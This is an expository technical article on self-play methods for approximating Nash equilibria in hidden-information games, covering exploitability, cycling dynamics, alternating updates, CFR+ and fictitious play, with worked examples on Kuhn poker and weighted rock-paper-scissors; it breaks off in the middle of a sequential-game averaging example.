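# Approximating Nash equilibria by self-play in games with hidden information: one model or a pool of opponents

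## Hidden information, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program against itself or against other policies produced by the same training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. For games with hidden information, of which poker is the usual example, the standard goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Researchers either train a single current model against the current version of its opponent or draw the learner's opponents from a pool of earlier or specially trained policies.

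### Games, information states and policies

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Go is a zero-sum game with perfect information, which means that the players move one at a time and both see the whole position and every earlier move. Texas hold'em has hidden information because neither player sees the other's private cards.

Simultaneous moves have the same effect as hidden cards. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software library of games and learning algorithms, shows this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the second player does the same, and both turn their papers over. The players now take turns, but the second cannot tell which of three positions the game is in, so the game plays exactly as it does with simultaneous moves.

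Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised to be small enough to solve completely, is a simple example. Each player puts one coin in the pot and receives one card from a deck of king, queen and jack. The third card stays hidden. Player one checks or bets one coin. After a check, player two may check or bet. A player facing a bet folds or calls, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet does not know whether the bettor has the king or the jack. A history is the full sequence of events, including the deal, so these two possibilities are different histories. They belong to the same information state, which is everything the player has seen and done so far in the game, so the player must use the same strategy in both. Each player can face two betting situations with each of three cards, so the game has twelve information states.

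A policy gives a probability for each legal action at each information state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. This definition works well only if the players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under this condition, if a player picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it to the end, there is a single policy, randomising afresh at each information state, that gives the same distribution of outcomes. So a player who draws one of fifty stored policies at the start of every game and sticks to it is, to an opponent, equivalent to a player using one policy.

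J(π₁, π₂) denotes player one's average payoff when player one uses policy π₁ and player two uses π₂. In a zero-sum game, player two's average payoff is then −J. If π₂ is fixed, player one faces an ordinary optimisation problem in which the opponent's moves are part of the environment, like the shuffle of the deck. A best response is a policy that maximises average payoff against a fixed opponent policy or a fixed mixture of policies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In two-player zero-sum games, but not in general, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value need not be zero. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a coin per hand even when both players play perfectly.

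### Why a good policy often has to randomise

Against a fixed opponent, some deterministic policy is always a best response, because a player loses nothing by always taking the action with the highest average payoff. A player needs to randomise only because the opponent can respond to its policy.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect of hidden information with matching pennies. The first player picks heads or tails, then the second player picks, and the first wins a point if the two match and loses a point if they differ. If the second player sees the first coin, they can win every time with a deterministic policy of picking the other side. If the first coin is hidden, the first player can learn and match any fixed choice by the second. In equilibrium, the second player picks each side half the time.

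Bluffing in Kuhn poker works the same way. Suppose player one holds the queen and checks, and player two bets. Player two always bets with the king, and bets the jack with probability b. Folding costs player one the coin already in the pot. Calling a bluff wins two coins, three better than folding, and calling a king loses two, one worse than folding. King and jack are equally likely, so calling and folding are equally good when 3b = 1. Player two should therefore bluff with one jack in three. If player two bluffs less often, player one profits by always folding the queen, and if player two bluffs more often, by always calling with it.

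When b is exactly one third, player one gains nothing by preferring either reply. In any mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes over earn the same, so the player's own payoffs give no reason to keep the equilibrium proportions. The only reason to keep them is that the opponent would profit from any others. This makes learning harder for a learner that adjusts its policy by following its own payoffs, because at the equilibrium, changing the proportions doesn't change its payoff.

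Fighting games have the same structure. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) builds a training environment from a minimalist fighting game, because the movements and attacks in such games counter one another in a circle and a player who commits to one option is easy to beat. These games are non-transitive, meaning that policy A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Ranking policies from strongest to weakest therefore means little, and beating one opponent is weak evidence that a policy will beat another.

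### Exploitability and NashConv

A better measure asks how much a perfect adversary would gain. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the standard formula for the exploitability of a pair of policies:

expl(π₁, π₂) = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

The maximum is over all of player one's possible policies π₁′, and the minimum is over all of player two's possible policies π₂′. The first term is what a best-responding player one earns against π₂. Player two wants J to be small, so the second term, with its minus sign, is what a best-responding player two earns against π₁. Halving the total gives the average earnings of an adversary who plays each seat half the time, which matters in games where one seat has an advantage.

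Adding and subtracting J(π₁, π₂) inside the formula's brackets splits the total into what player one would gain by switching to a best response and what player two would gain by doing so. Neither gain can be negative, since a player can always keep its current strategy. The sum is therefore zero only when neither player can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

NashConv is the same sum without the halving. Lanctot and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, and Fan and Farina define it as the average gain from deviating, so for two players the definitions in all three papers give the same number. Readers comparing results across papers still need to check which quantity a graph plots, because a NashConv of 0.2 is an exploitability of 0.1. In a pair with exploitability ε, one player can gain as much as 2ε by deviating if the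 other can gain nothing.

Exploitability is a worst-case measure in the units of the game's payoffs. Rudolph and colleagues argue that it is still useful in practice, because in complex games a strategy with low but nonzero exploitability tends to win reliably against real opponents. Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response across every information state, so in large games researchers estimate it by training opponents to exploit the strategy.

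### Weighted rock-paper-scissors

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a slightly misleading test of a learning method. Its equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, so a method that only pushed policies toward uniform play would appear to succeed. If rock beating scissors pays 2, while every other win pays 1 and ties pay 0, the equilibrium is no longer uniform and such a method would fail. Player one's payoffs are as follows.

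| Player one plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock earns 2s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − 2r.

The two seats are identical, so an equilibrium must pay each player zero, a fact that *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) also relies on in its analysis of larger relatives of the game. If one seat could guarantee more than zero, the other player could adopt the same policy and guarantee more than zero as well, and the payoffs could not sum to nothing. Against an equilibrium policy, then, no move may earn more than zero. That gives three conditions: 2s ≤ p, r ≤ s and p ≤ 2r. Put them in a chain and they read

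p ≤ 2r ≤ 2s ≤ p

which begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. Hence r = s and p = 2r, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. The chain leaves no room for a second solution.

Rock has the biggest prize but gets less than a third of the weight. The prize tempts the other player to choose rock, so paper has to appear twice as often as scissors to make rock unprofitable.

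If both players play uniformly, rock earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 against the opponent, paper earns 0 and scissors earns −1/3, so the best response is to play rock every time. By symmetry, a best-responding player two also earns 1/3, which makes the second term of the formula −1/3. The exploitability of uniform play is therefore [1/3 − (−1/3)] / 2 = 1/3, and its NashConv is 2/3. Deterministic play is more exploitable. Always playing rock or always playing paper has exploitability 1, and always playing scissors has exploitability 2, because the adversary can play rock and win the double prize.

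The results of direct matches don't show how exploitable a policy is. Every move earns zero on average against the equilibrium policy, so every policy does too, including one that always plays scissors. A long match between the least and most exploitable policies in this game would end roughly level.

### Reinforcement learning and PPO

All but the smallest games have too many information states for this kind of algebra, so a neural network replaces the table of probabilities, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights using the rewards the program receives in play. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the rest. The gap between an action's result and the average result expected at that point is its advantage, which the method estimates using a second learned function, the critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*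 (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which alternates between having several copies of the current policy play for a fixed number of steps and making several optimisation passes over that batch. Repeated passes over the same data can change a policy too much, so PPO computes the ratio between an action's new and old probability and removes any incentive to move it outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that the initial random policy got 0 and the best run 1, training with that band averaged 0.82, and training with no limit on the updates averaged −0.39. The objective can also include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. In self-play the learner is also adapting to its opponent's behaviour. Fan and Farina describe PPO, with a critic that receives more information about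 the game than the players do, as a widely used and competitive choice for this setting.

### The usual test games

Research on these methods relies on a handful of games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Kuhn poker, the smallest, has twelve information states. Leduc poker has six cards (king, queen and jack in two suits). Each player gets one private card, and a shared card is revealed between two rounds of betting. Rudolph and colleagues count 936 information states in it. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks, and a player who tries an occupied cell has to pick another. Dark hex is Hex with the stones hidden in the same way. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges of a board of hexagons, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges.

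Phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex on a 3-by-3 board have about six million information states each. Their "abrupt" versions, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn, have more than twenty million. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for these games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. They consider the poker games poor evidence about larger games, because doing well in the poker games means learning near-exact probabilities for a few recurring situations, while a policy for a large game must play sensibly in new situations.

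Dark hex also shows that hidden information doesn't always force a player to mix. On the 3-by-3 board, the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins. At each information state, it lists cells to try in order until the player finds an empty one. No adversary can exploit this policy, even one who knows the list. This approach fails in the abrupt version, where a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn, and the first player's average result at equilibrium drops from 1 to about 0.38. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that it also fails on the 4-by-4 board.

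### One current model or a pool

A single-model scheme keeps one current policy, or one for each seat, and trains it against the current opponent. Zhang and colleagues call the simplest form, in which the learner plays its own latest version, vanilla self-play. An opponent pool is a stored set of policies that the training procedure draws opponents from. Its members may be checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the model saved during training, or policies trained to beat earlier members.

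*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a typical checkpoint pool. At the start of each game, the procedure picks the newest checkpoint as the opponent with a set probability p and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the older ones. The opponent then stays fixed until the game ends. The pool is meant to avoid training against a copy of the current policy, which changes whenever the learner does.

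The two schemes are more closely related than they look. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) places several classical procedures in one framework and distinguishes them by the weights they put on the opponents available so far. Putting all the weight on the policy now in training gives independent learning, in which each player treats the other as part of the environment. Putting equal weight on every earlier policy gives fictitious play. Other weightings come from solving the meta-game, the small game in which each player's move is to pick one policy from its pool.

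In practice, the schemes differ in where they store information about earlier opponents. A single model can store it only in its own weights, or in a reference policy toward which a penalty pulls those weights, and each update may overwrite part of it. A pool stores it in frozen policies that later updates do not change, together with a rule for how often to bring each one back. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the current opponent plays only rock, the best response is always to play paper, and no game in the current batch penalises the learner for its weakness to scissors. A pool that still contains a scissors player supplies games that do.

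However, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, points out that old checkpoints may play in ways the learner already beats, and each game against them leaves one fewer game for training on the learner's current weaknesses.

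## Training one model against its latest opponent, and why it cycles

The simplest form of self-play keeps no old policies. In a game with two roles, it runs as follows:

1. Give each player a starting policy, such as uniform play.
2. Freeze player two's policy, let player one play many games against it, and improve player one's policy by reinforcement learning.
3. Freeze player one's new policy and train player two against it in the same way.
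4. Return to step 2, and stop when the computing budget runs out. The output is the last pair of policies.

The opponent doesn't change within a phase, so an algorithm such as PPO can run on each phase unmodified.

### Shared networks and phase lengths

One network can play both seats, but in a game like Kuhn poker, where the seats differ, its input has to include which seat it holds. A shared network learns from both players' decisions in every game, and what it learns in one seat can carry over to the other. However, the two seats' policies no longer update in turn. If the trainer freezes a copy of the network, trains the original against it in both seats and then replaces the copy, each seat has responded to the other's old policy. Training on one seat's games at a time only partly solves this, because changing the shared weights also changes play in the other seat. Separate networks let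 the trainer update one seat's policy while the other's stays fixed.

The trainer also has to choose how long each phase lasts. Training until the learner stops improving produces an approximate best response, but requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every phase. A phase can also be a single small update. If each batch raised an action's probability by 20 per cent, the upper end of PPO's usual clipping range, that probability would go from 1/3 to above 0.9 in six batches. So in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors, a few dozen batches can amount to a full best response.

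### The loop on weighted rock-paper-scissors

Suppose one shared policy starts at "always rock" and each training phase ends at an exact best response to the previous policy. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, so after three phases the policy is back at "always rock".

| New policy | Payoff against the policy it replaces | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 1 |
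| Scissors | 1 | 2 |
| Rock | 2 | 1 |

Each exploitability is what the next policy in the cycle earns.

Every policy in the cycle is more exploitable than uniform play, which needs no training. A training log that recorded only scores against the previous policy would still look like steady progress, because every phase ends in a clear win over that policy.

Separate policies for the two seats take longer to repeat. If player two starts at rock, the phases produce paper for player one, scissors for player two, rock for player one, paper for player two, scissors for player one and rock for player two. The seventh phase repeats the first. The exploitability of the pair is 1 after the first and fourth phases and 3/2 after the other four phases of the cycle.

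Starting at the equilibrium doesn't prevent cycling either. Every policy is a best response to the equilibrium policy, so a learner that drifts to "always rock" loses nothing during that phase. The next phase trains against rock, and the cycle begins. Some learning algorithms cannot stay at the equilibrium at all, because it requires random play. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some methods that estimate the value of each action can only express deterministic policies.

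### Small steps in the game f(x, y) = xy

Shorter phases avoid the jumps from one pure move to the next. Matching pennies can show whether they also avoid the cycle. Let y be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds one half, and x the same amount for the second player. The first player, who wants the coins to match, earns 4xy on average. Dropping the factor of 4 leaves f(x, y) = xy, which the second player chooses x to minimize and the first player chooses y to maximize. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Theorists usually let x and y be any real numbers, so that they don't have to keep them between −1/2 and 1/2.

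The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players follow their slopes continuously, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so (x, y) moves in a circle around the equilibrium. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a conservation law, like conservation of energy in classical mechanics.

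A computer has to take steps of some finite size h. If both players step at the same time, the update is

x′ = x − hy, y′ = y + hx

and squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from equilibrium grows by the factor 1 + h² at every step. Geometrically, each step runs along the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. With h = 0.1, a thousand steps multiply the distance by about 145. A smaller h slows the spiral but never turns it inwards.

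If the players alternate, the y player responds to the new x:

x′ = x − hy, y′ = y + hx′

Now the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays constant. At the new point it is x′² + y′² − hx′y′. Substituting for y′ gives x′² + y² + hx′y, and substituting for x′ gives x² + y² − hxy again. For h below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players stay on that ellipse, so they neither diverge nor converge to the equilibrium.

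With h = 1, the arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Both runs start at x = 1, y = 0.

| Update | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

After six updates, the alternating players are exactly back where they started, and the simultaneous players are eight times as far from equilibrium as they were at the start.

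Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the general version, in which each strategy is a list of numbers, a matrix gives the payoffs and the players can use different step sizes. If the step sizes are small enough, the strategies stay bounded and at least some minimum distance from the equilibrium. Almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning the players return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The alternating update is the same as the leapfrog method, which physicists use to simulate orbits and which approximately conserves energy over long periods. Alternating updates are also common in neural network training because the trainer can overwrite one network before updating the other, without storing the old weights.

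### Cycles and chaos when the strategies are probabilities

Real policies can't spiral outwards forever, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but they can still fail to settle down. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (Nan, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) studies alternating gradient steps in which each player moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities after every step. In its matching pennies example, one player starts by choosing heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/2. The NashConv of their current policies starts at 1/2 and, for any fixed step size η up to 1/2, never falls below that, however long training runs. The NashConv of their average policies after T rounds is at most 5/(4ηT), which is 0.0025 after a thousand rounds with η = 1/2. The paper also proves that the averages converge at a rate of 1/T in every finite matrix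 game, from every starting point, if the step size is small enough for the game.

When both players update simultaneously, their play can become chaotic instead of just cycling. Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule that keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ε × total), where ε is the step size. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that this rule is chaotic in zero-sum games when both players use it with a constant ε. The volume of a small region of possible running totals grows exponentially, so a tiny difference between two starting points can double within on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Earlier work had shown that the rule moves away from any equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Because the rule is also chaotic, the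 players' policies after many rounds are impossible to predict in practice. The result still holds if the players use different rules from the same family, or different or slowly shrinking step sizes.

These theorems cover exact updates in small games. Neural-network training adds sampling noise and often an entropy bonus, which changes the dynamics. Regularised self-play uses that effect deliberately.

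### Why average policies approach equilibrium

The averages in these examples converge even though the individual policies don't, and the reason takes only a few lines to derive. Let π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ be the policies in round t. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the best single fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the same opponents:

R₁ = max Σ J(π₁′, π₂ᵗ) − Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)

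R₂ = Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) − min Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂′)

The sums run over the T rounds, the maximum is over player one's policies π₁′, and the minimum is over player two's policies π₂′. Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs the players actually received, because whatever one player won, the other lost.

Now let π̄₂ be the average policy, in which player two picks one of the T policies at random before the game and plays it to the end. The average payoff against π̄₂ is the average of the payoffs against its members, so Σ J(π₁′, π₂ᵗ) = T · J(π₁′, π̄₂). The same holds for π̄₁. Dividing by T gives

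(R₁ + R₂) / T = max J(π₁′, π̄₂) − min J(π̄₁, π₂′)

The right-hand side is the NashConv of the two average policies. If each player's regret grows more slowly than T, the left-hand side shrinks to zero and the averages approach equilibrium. The regret of standard low-regret learners grows like √T, so NashConv falls like 1/√T. The derivation bounds only the average policies, so the latest pair can keep cycling while the averages converge.

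Averaging the policies from training is not enough to reach an equilibrium, as the rock-paper-scissors loop shows. Over complete cycles, the shared policy spends a third of its phases on each move, so its average is uniform play, which has an exploitability of 1/3 however long training continues. The regret formula gives the same number. In each round both seats hold the same move and earn zero, while always playing rock would have earned 1/3 per round against a uniform mixture. Each player therefore has a regret of T/3 after T rounds, so NashConv is 2/3 and exploitability is half that. Best-responding to the latest opponent leads to high regret. Fictitious play instead best-responds to the average of all earlier opponents.

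### Why alternation breaks the proof

The cancellation in that argument requires both players to count the same matches, and players who take turns updating don't. Player one's regret in round t comes from the match between π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ. Player two then learns against player one's new policy, so player two's regret comes from the match between π₁ᵗ⁺¹ and π₂ᵗ. The payoffs in the two regrets no longer cancel, and their difference stays in the sum.

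The gap mattered for CFR+, which researchers used to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Its original convergence proof relied on the regret argument above, although the algorithm alternates its updates. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm noticed the mistake and gave a counterexample. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) restates it in a simple game. Players X and Y each pick 0 or 1. X wins one point from Y if both pick 1, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Both players pick 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd rounds, and X updates first.

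X's regret counts the matches (0, 0) and (1, 1), which earn X a point every other round. Always picking 1 would have earned exactly as much, so X has no regret. Y's regret counts the matches after X has switched, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Y loses nothing in either, so Y has no regret. Yet both average policies pick 1 half the time. Against Y's average, X could earn 0.5 by always picking 1, and Y can't earn anything against X's, so the NashConv is 0.5 after any even number of rounds. (Burch and colleagues call this quantity exploitability. With the halving used here, the exploitability is 0.25.)

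X's updates cause the problem. In every odd round, Y has just picked 1, and X gives up a point by switching from 1 to 0.

### The repair for CFR+

Burch and colleagues turned this observation into a corrected formula. For alternating updates,

NashConv of the averages = (R₁ + R₂) / T − (average improvement)

where the improvement in round t is J(π₁ᵗ⁺¹, π₂ᵗ) − J(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ), player one's gain from the update against the opponent it has just faced. The averages are over player one's policies from rounds 1 to T and player two's from rounds 0 to T − 1. In the counterexample, the average improvement is −0.5, which accounts for the whole error. If a learning rule never makes player one worse off against the current opponent, the improvement can't be negative, and low regret again implies low NashConv.

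The remaining step was to show that CFR+ has this property. CFR (counterfactual regret minimisation) breaks the regret for a whole game into pieces and runs a small learner at every information state. Each learner uses regret matching. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the learner's policy, and it plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it plays uniformly. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, alternates the players' updates and gives later policies more weight in the average.

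Suppose a learner has totals of 3 and 1 for two actions, so it plays them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Against the current opponent, the actions earn 0 and 1, so the policy earns 1/4. The update subtracts 1/4 from the first total and adds 3/4 to the second, giving 2.75 and 1.75. The new policy plays the second action with probability 0.39 and would earn 0.39 against the same opponent. The proof shows that the new policy never earns less than the old one against the same opponent. The update raises the totals of actions that earn more than the policy's average and lowers the totals of those that earn less. If these changes are made one action at a time, none of them can bring the policy's earnings below the old average.

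We can extend this from one decision to the whole game by working backwards from the end. At a player's last decisions, the value of each action doesn't depend on anything the player does later, so the update leaves these values unchanged and improves only the choice between actions. One decision earlier, the action values can't have dropped, because later play is at least as good as before, and the update improves the choice there too. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that the player's total payoff against the opponent's current policy can't have fallen.

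CFR+ weights its average policy towards later rounds. The proof therefore uses a longer, hypothetical run in which each pair of policies appears one more time than the pair before it, so that the plain average of this run equals the weighted average of the real one. After t rounds, NashConv is at most 2Nℓ√(k/t), where N is the number of information states, ℓ is the range of the payoffs and k is the largest number of actions at any state. This worst-case bound matches the original one. In Kuhn poker, N is 12, ℓ is 4 and k is 2, so the bound guarantees a NashConv of 0.01 only after about 184 million rounds.

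The corrected formula also helps explain why alternation often works better in practice. Any positive improvement lowers the NashConv that a given amount of regret allows.

### Changing the definition of regret

Another fix is to count matches differently. When the players take turns updating, each policy faces two opponents, the one it was trained against and the one that then trains against it. Alternating regret therefore counts every opponent policy twice, against the player's policies before and after the update. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, show that the payoffs in the two players' alternating regrets cancel except in the first and last matches, and that the remainder never exceeds the range of the game's payoffs, however long training runs.

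This definition suits gradient learners well. Bailey and colleagues showed that, with unconstrained strategies, the squared size of a gradient player's strategy changes in proportion to the payoff it collects over these matches. The player's total payoff therefore depends only on its first and last strategies, and its alternating regret stays below a fixed bound whatever the opponent does. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) traces the idea of alternating regret to a 2022 analysis by Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras, which showed that the averages of alternating multiplicative weights converge at a rate of T^(−2/3). Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, improved this rate to (log T)/T for the unmodified rule. They avoid the mismatch by measuring both players' regret on the same matches, between the first player's new policy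 and the second player's old one.

Whether the latest policies converge can depend on whether the players update in turn or simultaneously. Nguyen and colleagues studied a variant of the learner inside CFR+ that treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones and adds half of the resulting regret before choosing a policy. With alternating updates, the policies themselves converge to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, but with simultaneous updates from the same starting point, there is a game in which the NashConv of the latest pair does not shrink to zero.

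With alternating updates, the version that adds the full forecast has achieved the best results on most benchmark games. It is also the solver inside Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Nobody has yet proved in general that this version's average or last policies converge, even in small matrix games.

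## Averaging past play: fictitious play and its neural version

A best response to one policy ignores every opponent that came before it, which is why training against the latest opponent went round in circles on weighted rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes each player respond to the average of all the opponent's policies so far:

1. Give each player a starting policy. This is also the player's first average.
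2. Find each player's best response to the opponent's current average.
3. Add each response to that player's average. If the average already contains t policies, the new one gets a weight of 1/(t+1) and the old average keeps the rest.
4. Return to step 2. The output is the final pair of averages.

Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that this procedure solves every finite two-player zero-sum game. Textbooks now usually have both players respond at the same time, but Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown updated the players' beliefs in a different order.

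### A trace on weighted rock-paper-scissors

If both players start with rock, they face identical situations, so one set of scores serves for both. Each move's score is the total it would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far. The best response is the move with the highest score, and the exploitability of the average strategy is that score divided by the number of rounds.

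| Round | Move added | Average (rock, paper, scissors) | Running scores | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −1, 1, −1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Paper | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | −3, 1, 1 | 1/4 |

The loop from the previous section also went from rock to paper, but it then switched immediately to scissors. After every full cycle, its average was uniform play, which has an exploitability of 1/3. Fictitious play keeps adding paper as long as the earlier rock still makes paper the best reply to all past play. By round 4, its average is less exploitable than uniform play, although it has never played scissors.

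Paper and scissors are now tied. If the players switch moves whenever there is a tie, they play scissors twice, rock twice and paper four times, and the scores return to −3, 1, 1. Those eight rounds contain the three moves in exactly the equilibrium proportions. The highest score stays at 1 throughout, so the exploitability after t rounds is 1/t.

If the players instead keep their current move at a tie, their runs of the same move get longer. The first runs are 4 papers, 4 scissors and 8 rocks, then 20 papers, 12 scissors and 16 rocks. After 16k² + 1 rounds the highest score is 4k + 1, so exploitability falls like 1/√t. After 1,025 rounds it is 0.032, compared with 0.001 under the other rule.

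In both cases only the average improves. The newest response is always a single, easily exploited move, so keeping only the last policy would gain nothing.

The guarantee also depends on both players following the procedure. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows that a player is using fictitious play can predict each move from the record and win every round. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) contrasts play against an arbitrary opponent, where the method's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with self-play, where the sum of the two players' regrets grows more slowly than that, so their average strategies approach equilibrium.

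### How fast the averages converge

Robinson's argument removes one row or column of the payoff table at a time. It implies that, if one player has m moves and the other has n, NashConv shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant that depends on the game. The bound is weak because halving it takes 16 times as many rounds in rock-paper-scissors, and 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many when each player has ten moves. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate was t^(−1/2) in every game, which would mean that four times as many rounds always halve the bound.

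*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that the conjecture fails if ties can be broken arbitrarily. In the paper's game, both players name a number from 1 to n, and the first player wins a point if the numbers match. With the worst possible choices at ties, NashConv shrinks only like t^(−1/n). The result left open whether the conjecture holds under a sensible tie-breaking rule, and the paper's simulations, with random tie-breaking on this game and on games with random payoffs, suggested that it might.

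Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that Karlin's rate holds for weighted rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, provided that both players start from the same policy. The result holds for any tie-breaking rule, so in the example above, sticking with the current move when there is a tie is about as slow as fictitious play can get.

In general, though, the conjecture is false even without ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten moves per player in which no tie occurs after the first round and NashConv shrinks like t^(−1/3). Nine of the moves form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play stays in one copy for a long phase before moving to the next. Phase k lasts about k² rounds and raises the highest running score by about k, as if fictitious play had started afresh on rock-paper-scissors. After k phases, about k³ rounds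 have passed and the highest score is about k². Dividing the score by the number of rounds gives about 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this result to a family of games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which NashConv shrinks like t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. With 20 moves the rate is t^(−1/4), and with 76 it is t^(−1/8). They also wrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. So no single negative power of t bounds NashConv under fictitious play in all games. It remains open whether fictitious play without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows, with an exponent that shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n for n moves per player.

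These games were specially designed, and the evidence suggests that fictitious play does better on random ones. Some of the slowness comes from moving in discrete steps, since a continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists several attempts to recover some of that speed. In anticipatory fictitious play, for example, each player responds to the opponent's past moves plus the move the opponent would make next. Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest move twice. In *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved that the optimistic version reaches a rate of 1/t in two-move games whose only equilibrium mixes both moves, and their tests on games with 15 moves showed the same pattern. Taking turns, which helps many of the learners in the previous section, doesn't bring a similar gain here. In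 matching pennies, the regret of alternating fictitious play still grows at least as fast as √t from nearly every starting point.

### Averaging policies in a sequential game

Rock-paper-scissors has one decision per player, so averaging policies means averaging three probabilities. A poker player makes several decisions in a row. We could treat each complete plan for the game as one move, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information states. Even in Kuhn poker, a player has six information states with two actions each, which gives 64 plans. Storing one average probability for each action at each information state takes much less memory, but computing it by weighting all past policies equally at each state generally gives the wrong average.

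Suppose a player first chooses to stop or continue and, after continuing, chooses left or right. The player has two past policies, A and B, and the average should give them equal weight.

| | Probability of continuing | Probability of left after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plain average of the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
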